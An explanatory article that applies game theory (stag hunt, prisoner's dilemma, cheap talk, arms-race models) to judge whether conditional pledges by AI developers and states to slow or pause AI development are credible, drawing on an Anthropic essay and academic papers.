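# Credibility of conditional restraint pledges between AI developers and states

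## What a conditional pledge to slow AI says, and the game behind it

A conditional restraint pledge is a statement by an AI developer or a government that it will slow, limit or stop its development of AI if named rivals do the same. Many people who build AI systems think that rapid progress raises the risk of accidents, misuse and loss of human control, but a company or country that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful rival. A conditional pledge seems to avoid this problem because the speaker does not have to slow down until its rivals do. Rivals may doubt the pledge for the same reason, since a developer with no intention of slowing could make it just as easily.

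Public support for some kind of joint slowdown grew during 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts how the heads of several American AI companies came out that year in favour of "pacing", which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. The tools for judging promises to slow down are older and come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

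### What a pledge has to settle

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that can design their own successors. Near the end, the company pledges that if there were systems for checking that developers elsewhere had really slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers "at or near the frontier" (those with the most capable models) verifiably did so too. "We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own conduct, which can change without anyone breaking a promise. The pledge is therefore a little weaker than Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, which reads it as a market leader declaring itself prepared to halt its most lucrative work.

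Anthropic also wrote, in a passage that Felstead quotes with approval, that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A rival deciding how to respond would also want to know who has to act, what exactly they have to stop, and what happens if somebody refuses. Anthropic's own sentence leaves much of this fuller list unspecified.

The essay calls for several well-resourced developers in more than one country to all stop under the same conditions. It doesn't name them, so a developer some way behind the leaders cannot tell whether its refusal would release everyone else from the pledge. What must stop is also unclear, because "slow down" and "temporarily pause" are different commitments, and either could apply to large training runs, research on better algorithms, or only the release of finished models.

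Anthropic would join a pause once verification exists and others are slowing, but it did not say what danger or level of capability should trigger one. The stated purpose is to let society and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) catch up. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objected that this does not settle what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, or who would verify that it had. The essay also does not specify who would judge compliance, though Anthropic said it would do research towards the systems that a credible pause would need.

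The sentence is clear only about what happens if the others do not slow down, and it implies that Anthropic would then owe nothing. The company acknowledged that it could pause alone immediately, but thought this would accomplish much less because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation it considers missing.

A statement of willingness need not be as detailed as a draft treaty, but more complete designs exist. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting defined safety thresholds. In one version, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. This version specifies what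 triggers a pause, what work it covers, when it ends and who decides.

### Three ways to make the promise conditional

Pledges also differ in what the speaker does while it waits. In the simplest form, "we will if you will", the speaker keeps racing until it sees the rival slow down. Anthropic's sentence takes this form. Such a pledge protects the speaker well, but two rivals can both make it, both keep it, and still race forever because each is waiting for the other to slow down first.

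A pledge with an escape clause, "we will unless you do not", means that the speaker restrains itself now but may resume if a rival presses ahead. This reverses the default from racing, under "we will if you will", to restraint when nobody knows what the rival is doing. Who decides that the rival has pressed ahead matters a great deal, because a speaker that judges this for itself can abandon the pledge on a suspicion.

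A developer can also say "we will first, and continue if you follow". It slows down before the rival has done anything, ideally for a stated period, and returns to its earlier pace if nobody joins. Hearing nothing from the rival is therefore a reason to stop waiting, whereas under an escape clause the developer would keep up its restraint.

### The game

Whether any of these promises should change what a rival does depends on what both sides want, which a small game can make precise. Two developers (or two states) each choose whether to slow or to race, once and without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the developer whose choices label the rows, and the second is its rival's.

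| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival slows, the developer gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing, so it prefers to slow. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing, so it prefers to race. The same holds for the rival. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both slow and one where both race. In each, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer the equilibrium where both slow.

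Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, but either can catch rabbits without the other's help. Some writers on AI call the same game a "trust dilemma", and slowing does require trust that the rival will slow too. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is worth more only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A developer that wants everyone to slow down will therefore still race if it thinks the rival has an even chance of racing.

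Now raise the payoff for racing against a rival that slows from 3 to 5 and leave everything else alone.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 5 rather than 4 if the rival slows, and 2 rather than 0 if it races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both slowed. Confidence in the rival doesn't help, because a developer certain that its rival will slow still does better by racing. A developer whose payoff from racing while its rival slows is 3 is a conditional cooperator, which prefers to slow if its rival slows, while one whose payoff is 5 is a determined racer.

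### What the numbers stand for

Each payoff combines everything the developer or state itself cares about. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write that the first country to build human-level AI might gain new markets, geopolitical leverage, military advantage and influence over technical standards. They weigh these gains against the dangers of hurrying, which include an AI that nobody controls, amateurs using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and an escalating crisis between great powers. Fudenberg and Koh use a narrower payoff. In their model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. They leave out harm to anyone else, and note that firms which took it into account would find pacing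 easier to sustain.

One way to build the numbers in the tables is to start with a payoff of 4 for each developer when both slow. If either races, the accident risk lowers both payoffs by 2. Falling behind lowers a developer's payoff by a further 2, and a lead adds 1. When both race, neither gains a lead and both carry the risk, so each gets 2. When only one races, it gets 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 and the other gets 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. If a lead adds 3 instead of 1, the lone racer gets 5. That changes the game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, because the lead is now worth more to the racer than the risk it creates for itself.

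### Why people disagree about which game it is

Press coverage has tended to assume the harsher game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described everyone as possibly safer slowing together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, because slowing alone is the worst outcome in each. The tables differ in what a developer would do if it knew that its rival had slowed. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) addresses this question, arguing that the advantages of leadership would give every state and business a strong incentive to defect from a moratorium.

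Katzke and Futerman take the opposite view of competition between states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and the breakdown of a country's own political institutions, so a state confident that its adversary was holding back would not want to go ahead. They add that the more the two sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race, the less confidence each needs. In their illustration, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual defection 1. The printed table gives a lone defector 0 and a lone cooperator 2, but their argument requires the reverse order. With those two values swapped, cooperating is the better choice once the other side is more than one-ninth likely to cooperate. The game in the table above is also a stag hunt, but it requires much more trust, with a threshold of two thirds.

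*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for how large the danger must be to make the race a stag hunt. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* the size of the loss if it does not, and *q* the probability of losing control. If nobody builds, each side gets 0. A side that builds while the other pauses expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which falls below 0 once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race is a stag hunt when the risk is above 10%. The threshold is 1% if catastrophe is ninety-nine times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

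The cost of losing the race does not appear in that formula. The essay treats this as an answer to people who dwell on how terrible losing would be, but it is only a partial answer. The same essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks any arms-control equilibrium would be extremely unstable because breaking out is too easy, and the commentator Hunter Ash, who fears a rival that builds in secret and wins outright. Their fear affects how much trust a side needs, even where it doesn't change the type of game. If the payoff for slowing alone in the first table above falls from 0 to −2, the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence required rises from two thirds to four fifths.

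Small changes in the assumed payoffs can also prove less than they first appear to. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff is 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. They argue that racing is more dangerous, and winning less decisive, than its advocates suppose, so they cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 and conclude that racing no longer dominates. That is strictly correct, but racing now ties with restraint if the other side holds back, and still does better if the other side races. A cautious state would need some further reason to choose restraint.

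Some models produce neither game. In the experimental race studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each in a round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe, so they have no shared interest in restraint within a single round. Game theorists call this "deadlock". Over the whole race, however, unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Always playing safe is worth 59 to each player, while always playing unsafe is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so joint restraint becomes the better outcome once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. For people who think the risk is well below that, declining to slow down is consistent with game theory.

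Fudenberg and Koh find a similar progression in a richer model, where two firms continuously adjust their speed and observe each other's. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt, and at high risk only pacing is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state be ahead of the other and find conditions in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard sees an opportunity and races. They also stress that states act on the danger as they perceive it. Two governments with identical real interests could therefore believe they are playing different games, and neither can see the payoffs the other perceives.

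All these tables describe a single choice, but real developers interact repeatedly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because developers can threaten retaliation and hope for reciprocity. They also observe that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma will also solve the stag hunt, which is easier to solve.

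### Four terms for promises

Katzke and Futerman write that in a stag hunt, a credible commitment to cooperate if the other side does is enough to get the other side to cooperate. The difficulty is making the commitment credible, and economists have a few terms for discussing this problem.

Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". A chief executive who tells an interviewer that the company would slow down if its competitors did is using cheap talk, at least if nobody would later hold the remark against the company.

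A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. "I will slow" is self-committing in the first table, because a developer that expects its rival to believe the promise and slow gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. It is not self-committing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the developer would do better by breaking it.

*Self-signalling* is a stricter test, which a promise passes when the speaker would want it believed only if they meant to keep it. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) traces the test to the game theorist Robert Aumann. For example, someone who wants above all to eat with a friend has no reason to tell them "I'm going to the restaurant by the station" unless it is true.

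A promise is *self-serving* if the speaker gains from having it believed, whether or not the speaker plans to keep it. "I will slow" is self-serving in both tables, because even a developer that plans to race gets more when its rival slows (3 or 5, depending on the table) than when its rival races (2).

In the stag hunt, a promise to slow is both self-committing and self-serving, and economists have long disputed whether a listener can learn anything from such a promise.

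## What the promise tells a rival when each side knows the other's interests

Even when two developers know each other's interests, each can be unsure what the other will do. In the stag hunt, both players can know all the payoffs without knowing which of the two equilibria they will reach. A promise to slow could help by making the rival more confident that they will reach the better one.

Each side needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will slow before it slows too. A developer that races when its rival would have slowed gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, while one that slows when its rival races gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. The confidence it needs is the loss from slowing alone divided by the sum of the two losses, or 2/(1 + 2).

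### Aumann's argument

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise cannot supply the missing confidence. In his example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. This game requires more confidence than the AI example, since a hunter must be more than 7/8 sure of the other before hunting stag, but the same argument applies to both.

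Suppose developer A tells developer B, "I will slow." A would say this even if it meant to race, because a racing developer gets 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races. A would also say it if it meant to slow, so B learns nothing from the promise about whether A will keep it. If B thought beforehand that A was as likely to race as to slow, it should still think so, and should race.

Baliga and Morris describe how A could plan to race even though it does best if both slow. A may expect B to ignore the promise and play safe, while seeing some chance that B will believe it. Unless A puts that chance above two thirds, it does better by racing. It still makes the promise because it loses nothing by doing so. B's doubts therefore give A a reason to race, which makes the doubts correct. If A is instead sure that B will believe the promise, A slows, and B is right to believe it.

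Aumann's argument therefore leaves open whether A will break its promise. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) quotes his conclusion that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do". In his work with Reinhard Selten on how players choose between equilibria, John Harsanyi had given weight to both the payoffs of an equilibrium and the risk of aiming for it. Charness reports that after reflecting on Aumann's argument, Harsanyi kept only the test of risk, which favours racing whenever the confidence needed for restraint is above one half.

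### Farrell's reply

Joseph Farrell thought B has good reason to believe A's promise to slow if the promise is self-committing, meaning that slowing is A's best move when A expects B to believe it. On this view, B can believe the promise even though an A already set on racing would have made it too.

Farrell and Rabin later compared the two tests. In the stag hunt, "I will slow" is self-committing but not self-signalling, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is neither. They conclude that talk is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that Aumann's argument about the stag hunt has force, but suspect that talk will "do a good deal" to help the hunters cooperate.

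Farrell and Rabin base their suspicion on how people use language. Rational players can always all treat messages as noise, even when nobody has a reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin consider this an absurd prediction, because real listeners start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That is a good reply to the view that all cheap talk is meaningless, but a weaker one to Aumann, who also asks why A wants B to believe the promise and finds that A gains from B's belief whatever A plans to do.

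Farrell had suggested more specifically in 1988, in a passage Charness quotes, that the answer may depend on whether the speaker chooses its move before or after it speaks. If it has already chosen, Farrell found Aumann's criticism "compelling"; if it has not, he thought the matter "rather unclear". Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, turned this suggestion into a formal result. In their model, the speaker first makes clear which statements it is choosing between, such as "I will slow" and "I will race". The listener believes what it hears as long as the speaker would act on any statement on the list if the listener believed it.

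A developer that has not yet decided passes this test. Whichever move it announces, its rival makes the same move, and the developer then does best by keeping its word. Announcing "I will race" therefore gives it a payoff of 2 and announcing "I will slow" gives it 4, so it says "I will slow". A developer that has secretly decided to race fails the test, because it would rather say that it had slowed and get 3 instead of 2. In that case, talk does not rule out any of the three equilibria: both sides slowing, both racing, or each slowing with probability two thirds.

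Schlag and Vida assume a listener who believes whatever can be believed, which nearly assumes what Aumann denies. But they do show that Farrell's position is consistent, and in Charness's laboratory test it also made a large difference whether players spoke before or after choosing. Frontier developers often fall between these two cases. A company that promises to slow a project it will plan next year has not yet chosen. One that has bought the chips and is halfway through a large training run can still stop, but it has less reason to because it has already paid most of the cost, so a rival should be more suspicious of its assurances.

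Another of Farrell and Rabin's examples is closer to a restraint pledge. Two firms compete in the same market every month, and one says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Suppose both would return to full output if either cheated. Each firm's best reply is to join the arrangement, so the invitation is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat still earns more in the month when its rival cuts back. Farrell and Rabin add in a footnote that the invitation would become self-signalling if the retaliation left the cheater worse off than if nobody had cut back.

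Under the AI payoffs, a developer that deceives its rival for one period gains 1, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If the rival then returns to the old race, the deceiver comes out ahead. But if the betrayal leads to three periods of a more reckless race, in which the deceiver gets 1.5 per period instead of 2, it loses 1.5 in total and would have done better not to win its rival's trust. The rival would also have to be willing to run that more reckless race.

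### What a racing developer gains when its rival slows

Aumann's argument depends on a racing developer wanting its rival to slow. In the stag hunt it does, because its payoff is 3 if the rival slows and 2 if the rival races. The table below varies the payoff of 3 and keeps the other three at 4, 2 and 0.

| Payoff for racing while the rival slows | Is "I will slow" self-committing? | Is it self-signalling? | Confidence needed before slowing |
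|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | No | None is enough |
| 3 | Yes | No | More than 2/3 |
| 2 | Yes | Borderline | More than 1/2 |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | More than 2/5 |

If a developer gets 1 from racing while its rival slows and 2 when both race, then a developer that means to race wants its rival to race too. It would not want to persuade the rival to slow, so only a developer that means to slow has a reason to say "I will slow", and its rival can believe it. If the developer gets exactly 2 in both cases, it doesn't care what its rival does when it races and gains nothing by lying. Baliga and Morris count this case as passing their test.

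They call the effect of one side's action on the other a *spillover*. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest in a new technology. Investing costs 90, and each investor earns back 100, but only if both invest. A firm also receives *x* whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself, so *x* doesn't affect whether it should invest. But *x* does affect whether its promise to invest is informative. If *x* is 1, a firm that doesn't intend to invest still wants the other to, so its promise fails Aumann's test. If *x* is −1, perhaps because the other firm's new software makes it harder to do business together, a firm that doesn't intend to invest would rather the other didn't either, so the promise passes. As long as both firms want to invest together, a rise in *x* makes investing together better for both but makes their promises less informative.

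Most models of the AI race fit the row of the table where the payoff is above 2, though this assumption is often left unstated. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger to both firms depends on whichever is ahead. If two firms start level and one of them races, that firm alone sets the level of danger, so its rival's decision to slow leaves the danger unchanged and raises the racing firm's profits. If the racing firm starts behind, a slower leader can both raise its profits and reduce the danger. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* earn 2.4 in a round for playing unsafe against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one.

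The model in Roussel and colleagues gives the same result for states. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, moderate technological uncertainty, and a catastrophe exactly as bad as victory is good, their formulas give each state a payoff of 0.50 if both pause and 0.28 if both race. A state that races alone gets 0.48, and one that pauses alone gets 0.22. This is a stag hunt in which each side must be about 70% confident that the other will pause, close to the two thirds in the simpler example. A racing state gains 0.20 when its rival pauses. It would gain something however bad a catastrophe would be, because it becomes more likely to win and because a rival that wins after pausing does not lose control of its system.

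The best argument for a payoff below 2 is that racing alone could provoke a war. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a nuclear-armed state might attack a rival's project rather than let it reach superintelligence, but might hold back if it thought its own chances of winning were good enough. A state that had slowed while its rival pulled ahead would not expect to win. The lone racer could then be in more danger than in a close race, and would have a reason to want competition. But the slowed state could instead start racing again, which would be less drastic than starting a war. The argument hardly applies to companies, since they do not use military force against each other. Among companies at least, a developer that intends to race will usually want its rivals to slow, so its promise remains self-serving.

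### What the word "if" adds

When interests are known, the conditional pledge "I will slow if you slow" gives the rival less information than the plain "I will slow" considered so far. In the stag hunt, the rival can already work out from the payoffs that the developer would want to slow if it expected the rival to slow, so the conditional pledge only describes a preference the rival already knows. A plain "I will slow" at least points to one of the two equilibria.

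When both sides choose at once, A's pledge rules out only the outcome in which A races while B slows, and B's pledge rules out only the reverse. That leaves both slowing or both racing, the same two equilibria they already had to choose between. Neither can see the other's choice before making its own, so "if you slow" can only mean "if I am confident enough that you will slow". In the stag hunt, this requires more than two-thirds confidence.

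If B sees A's move before choosing its own, A can predict how B will respond. When A slows, a conditional cooperator gets 4 by slowing too and 3 by racing, so it slows. A determined racer gets 4 by slowing and 5 by racing, so it races. A therefore slows when B is a conditional cooperator, because A will get 4, whereas if it raced, B would race too and A would get 2. A races when B is a determined racer, because slowing would leave A with 0. B's ability to see the first move removes the need for trust, but its promise has no effect, because A decides based on B's payoffs and would make the same choice if B had stayed silent.

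Even the determined racer will slow if it moves first and its rival is a conditional cooperator. It would like to get 5 by racing while the rival slows, but the rival will race if it sees the first mover racing. The first mover therefore chooses between 4 if both slow and 2 if both race. This assumes that it cannot speed up again once the rival has slowed. In practice either developer can change its pace at any time, so it matters how quickly the other would notice.

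Fudenberg and Koh allow for such changes of pace. In one of their examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival slows down until the rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both firms stay out of danger permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In that case, slowing for a while is worth 0.3396 to the leader on the model's scale, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. Although the loss is only about 1.5%, a leader that knows its rival will never slow has no reason to slow down itself.

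A conditional pledge also contains a threat to race if the rival does. That threat is credible only if racing is better than slowing alone, as it is in the stag hunt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the threat initially fails. A race that begins at the start of a three-year pause carries an 80% risk, compared with 2.3% if both sides cooperate throughout. The leader would therefore rather keep waiting than race in response to a rival's breakout. The rival can see this, so it has less to fear from breaking the agreement. After about six months, safety research has made a race survivable enough that the threat is credible. A developer known to be very afraid of racing may therefore find it harder to hold others to a conditional pledge.

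### When several rivals have to slow

AI has more than two frontier developers. Suppose a developer has four rivals, gets 4 for slowing only if all of them slow, and does as badly if one of them races as it did when its only rival raced. It now needs to be two-thirds confident that all four will slow. If the four decide independently and it trusts each equally, the probability that all four slow is *q*⁴, where *q* is its confidence that each will slow. For *q*⁴ to exceed 2/3, *q* must exceed about 0.90. Confidence of 80% would be more than enough with one rival, but 80% confidence in each of four gives only a 41% chance that they all slow.

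The confidence a developer needs in each rival depends heavily on whether the four rivals decide independently and whether all of them must slow. They may not decide independently, because they watch each other and may answer to the same government. If all four were certain to make the same choice, two-thirds confidence in any one of them would be enough. The developer also may not need all four to slow. If it needs only three of them, any three, then about 0.71 confidence in each is enough. A pledge that names the rivals that matter and says how many must join could therefore require much less trust than one that waits for everybody.

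Roussel and colleagues, whose model has two states, expect that additional players would shrink the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. Moving in turn would help if everyone could see the earlier moves. The last of several conditional cooperators would slow if all the others had, the one before it could rely on this, and so on back to the first. But if the last player is determined to race, everyone ahead of it can foresee this, and none of them slows.

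### Is racing always the better choice?

None of this would matter if every developer did better by racing whatever its rivals did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes and rejects the popular argument for that view, which is that if we don't build it, they will. That argument gives a reason to race when a rival races, but it doesn't address what to do if the rival stops. For racing to be better in that case too, it would have to be worth more than 4.

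*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, calls pausing "robustly dominated", meaning that no rational actor concerned for its own survival could choose it, however dangerous superintelligence might be. It argues that a state that pauses might lose an astronomically large prize to a rival that secretly defects, whereas a state that defects risks only sanctions or military strikes if caught. Because nobody can say how likely secret defection is, the essay concludes that a state should choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is to defect.

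Minimising worst-case regret is a way of choosing under uncertainty about a rival, and the choice it favours depends on the payoffs, so it does not show that pausing is dominated. In the stag hunt, a developer's worst regret is 1 if it races and 2 if it slows. The rule therefore favours racing, even though the developer would do better by slowing if its rival slowed. With the corrected payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, the worst regret is 8 for racing (getting 2 instead of 10) and 1 for slowing (getting 0 instead of 1), so the rule favours slowing. In general, it favours racing when a developer would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival will slow for slowing to be the better choice, and slowing when it would need less confidence than that.

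The conclusion also depends on the prize being worth winning. A commenter on the essay objected that AI systems might end up in control, in which case the defector would lose along with everyone else and have no reason to cheat. The essay's author conceded that the model assumes a prize with positive value, and that the prize is a lottery if victory might bring catastrophe. This is a large concession because the argument was meant to hold at any level of danger. The essay argues more convincingly that a race to superintelligence may end for good once somebody wins. A loser would then have no later round in which to retaliate, which weakens the hope that repeated dealings will keep developers honest.

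In several models that let the level of danger vary, racing is not always the better choice. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits are conditional cooperators, which prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, a cost omitted from any comparison that holds the rival's choice fixed.

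Fudenberg and Koh derive two exact limits for the danger of racing, which they express as an equivalent constant rate of disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it falls as its rival's capability grows, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth two firms get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety, permanent joint restraint cannot be an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm does better by slowing at least briefly, even against a rival that always races. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each firm's best course depends on what it expects the other to do.

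Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with the same evenly matched states and 15% risk as before, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does only if a catastrophe is less than about 0.76 times as bad as victory is good. If a catastrophe is between 0.76 and about 2.2 times as bad, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 2.2, each prefers to pause even if the other races.

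## What the promise tells a rival when interests are hidden

Developers and governments rarely know each other's payoffs. A rival cannot see how dangerous a developer thinks AI is, how far ahead the developer is, how hard its investors or government are pushing it, or what it would do with a lead. Economists call such facts private information, and any of them can affect whether the rival should believe a promise to slow down.

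A developer's view of the danger matters because it helps determine which game the developer thinks it is playing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), even those trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Public alarm is weak evidence of a willingness to slow, because a chief executive could sincerely fear AI and still lead a company that races hard to build it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

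A developer's position is hard to judge because its released models may be well behind the ones it uses internally. Pressure from investors or a government raises the developer's payoff from racing while its rival slows, perhaps from 3 to 5. The developer's plans for using a lead affect the rival's payoffs instead. If the rival expected the winner to share the benefits, its payoff from slowing alone might be 1 rather than 0, and the confidence it needs that the developer will slow before doing so itself would fall from two thirds to one half.

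### When both kinds of developer make the same promise

Suppose half of all developers are conditional cooperators, which get 3 from racing while their rival slows, and half are determined racers, which get 5. Developer A knows which kind it is, but developer B does not. A says, "I will slow if you slow." If B knew A's interests, it could work this out for itself. Here, B most wants to find out which kind A is, and the pledge is relevant because only a conditional cooperator could make it truthfully.

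But a determined racer would say it too. If B believes the pledge and slows, a determined racer gets 5 instead of 2, and a conditional cooperator gets 4 instead of 2. Both kinds therefore always make the pledge, which game theorists call "pooling". The probability that A is a conditional cooperator, given that it made the pledge, is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

The promise has not changed B's belief, which is still below the two thirds B needs to slow. Even if B assumes that every conditional cooperator will keep its word, slowing is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, while racing is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. B therefore races even if it is a conditional cooperator. A can predict this, so it races too. In a quarter of all pairings, both developers are conditional cooperators that would have liked to slow together, but neither can show the other that it is one.

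The pledge would carry information if enough determined racers stayed silent. If only a fraction *s* of them made the pledge, B's belief that a pledger is a conditional cooperator would rise to 1/(1 + *s*), which is more than two thirds when *s* is less than one half. But conditional cooperators would then slow for anyone who made the pledge, so the silent racers would do better by making it too.

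If 80% of developers were conditional cooperators, B would already be confident enough to slow, provided it expected every conditional cooperator to slow. B would still learn nothing from the pledge about which kind of developer A is, but the pledge might help two conditional cooperators settle on the better equilibrium.

*Racing to Ruin* finds a similar pattern when each firm fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is crazy, so halving those odds cuts the chance by about three quarters.

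### How a few determined racers can make everyone arm

In the two-kind example, a small share of determined racers does little harm. If they made up 5% of developers, conditional cooperators would be more than confident enough to slow down. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how the same 5% can make everyone race when developers' interests differ by degree.

In their model, two countries each decide, once and at the same time, whether to acquire new weapons. Arming costs a country *c*, which only that country knows. The cost can include money, moral reluctance and the value of other uses of its resources. A country that arms alone gains μ from its advantage, and a country that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses *d*.

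| | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Country does not arm** | 0 | −*d* |
| **Country arms** | μ − *c* | −*c* |

A country whose cost *c* is below μ arms regardless of what its rival does, like a determined racer. A country whose cost is between μ and *d* prefers to match its rival. If it thinks the rival will arm with probability *p*, it arms when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*.

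Let μ be 4 and *d* be 100, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 80. The 5% of countries with costs below 4 always arm. A country that expects only those 5% to arm will arm if its own cost is below 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8, and 11% of countries have costs that low. Every country can work this out, so each expects at least an 11% chance of facing an armed rival. That raises the cut-off to about 14.6 and the share that arms to 18%. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, even though 95% of these countries would have preferred that neither side arm.

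Fear spreads to everyone in this way if, for every cost *c*, the share of countries with costs no higher than *c* is at least *c*/*d*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the "multiplier condition". In the example, half of all countries have costs below 40, which is more than the required 40%. The condition fails if low-cost countries are rare enough or if each side is nearly certain of the other's cost of arming, so the spiral requires real uncertainty about that cost.

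The spread can also stop if some countries would rather stay unarmed even against an armed rival. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) analyzes this case. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 120 and the other numbers stay the same, about 3% of countries always arm and 17% never do. The share that arms then grows only from 3% to 17%.

Publicly revealing one side's interests can also be enough. Suppose everyone knows that one country's cost is above 8.8 in the original example. That country is willing to stay unarmed if the only rivals that would arm against it are the 5% that always arm. Any other rival can foresee this and stay unarmed too. An AI developer that could prove its reluctance to race might therefore calm a rival without learning anything about that rival.

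### How costless messages can reduce arming

In this model, a treaty that nobody can enforce is cheap talk, and every country, whether or not it plans to arm, wants its rival to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every country would still arm under the most obvious way of making messages informative, in which countries with arming costs below some level speak aggressively and all others speak peacefully.

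Both sides announce either "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing whether to arm. In the proposed solution, the most and least aggressive countries make the same announcement.

| Country | Cost of arming | Message | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Low | Dove | Always arms |
| Fairly tough | Medium | Hawk | Arms unless its rival also said Hawk |
| Normal | High | Dove | Arms only if its rival said Hawk |

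A very tough country says Dove so that normal rivals will stay unarmed, while a normal country says Dove because saying Hawk would draw it into more arms races. A fairly tough country cares most about matching its rival's choice, so it says Hawk. This makes the rival more likely to arm, but the country then knows for certain what the rival will do. When two countries both say Hawk, each learns that the other is not very tough, so neither arms.

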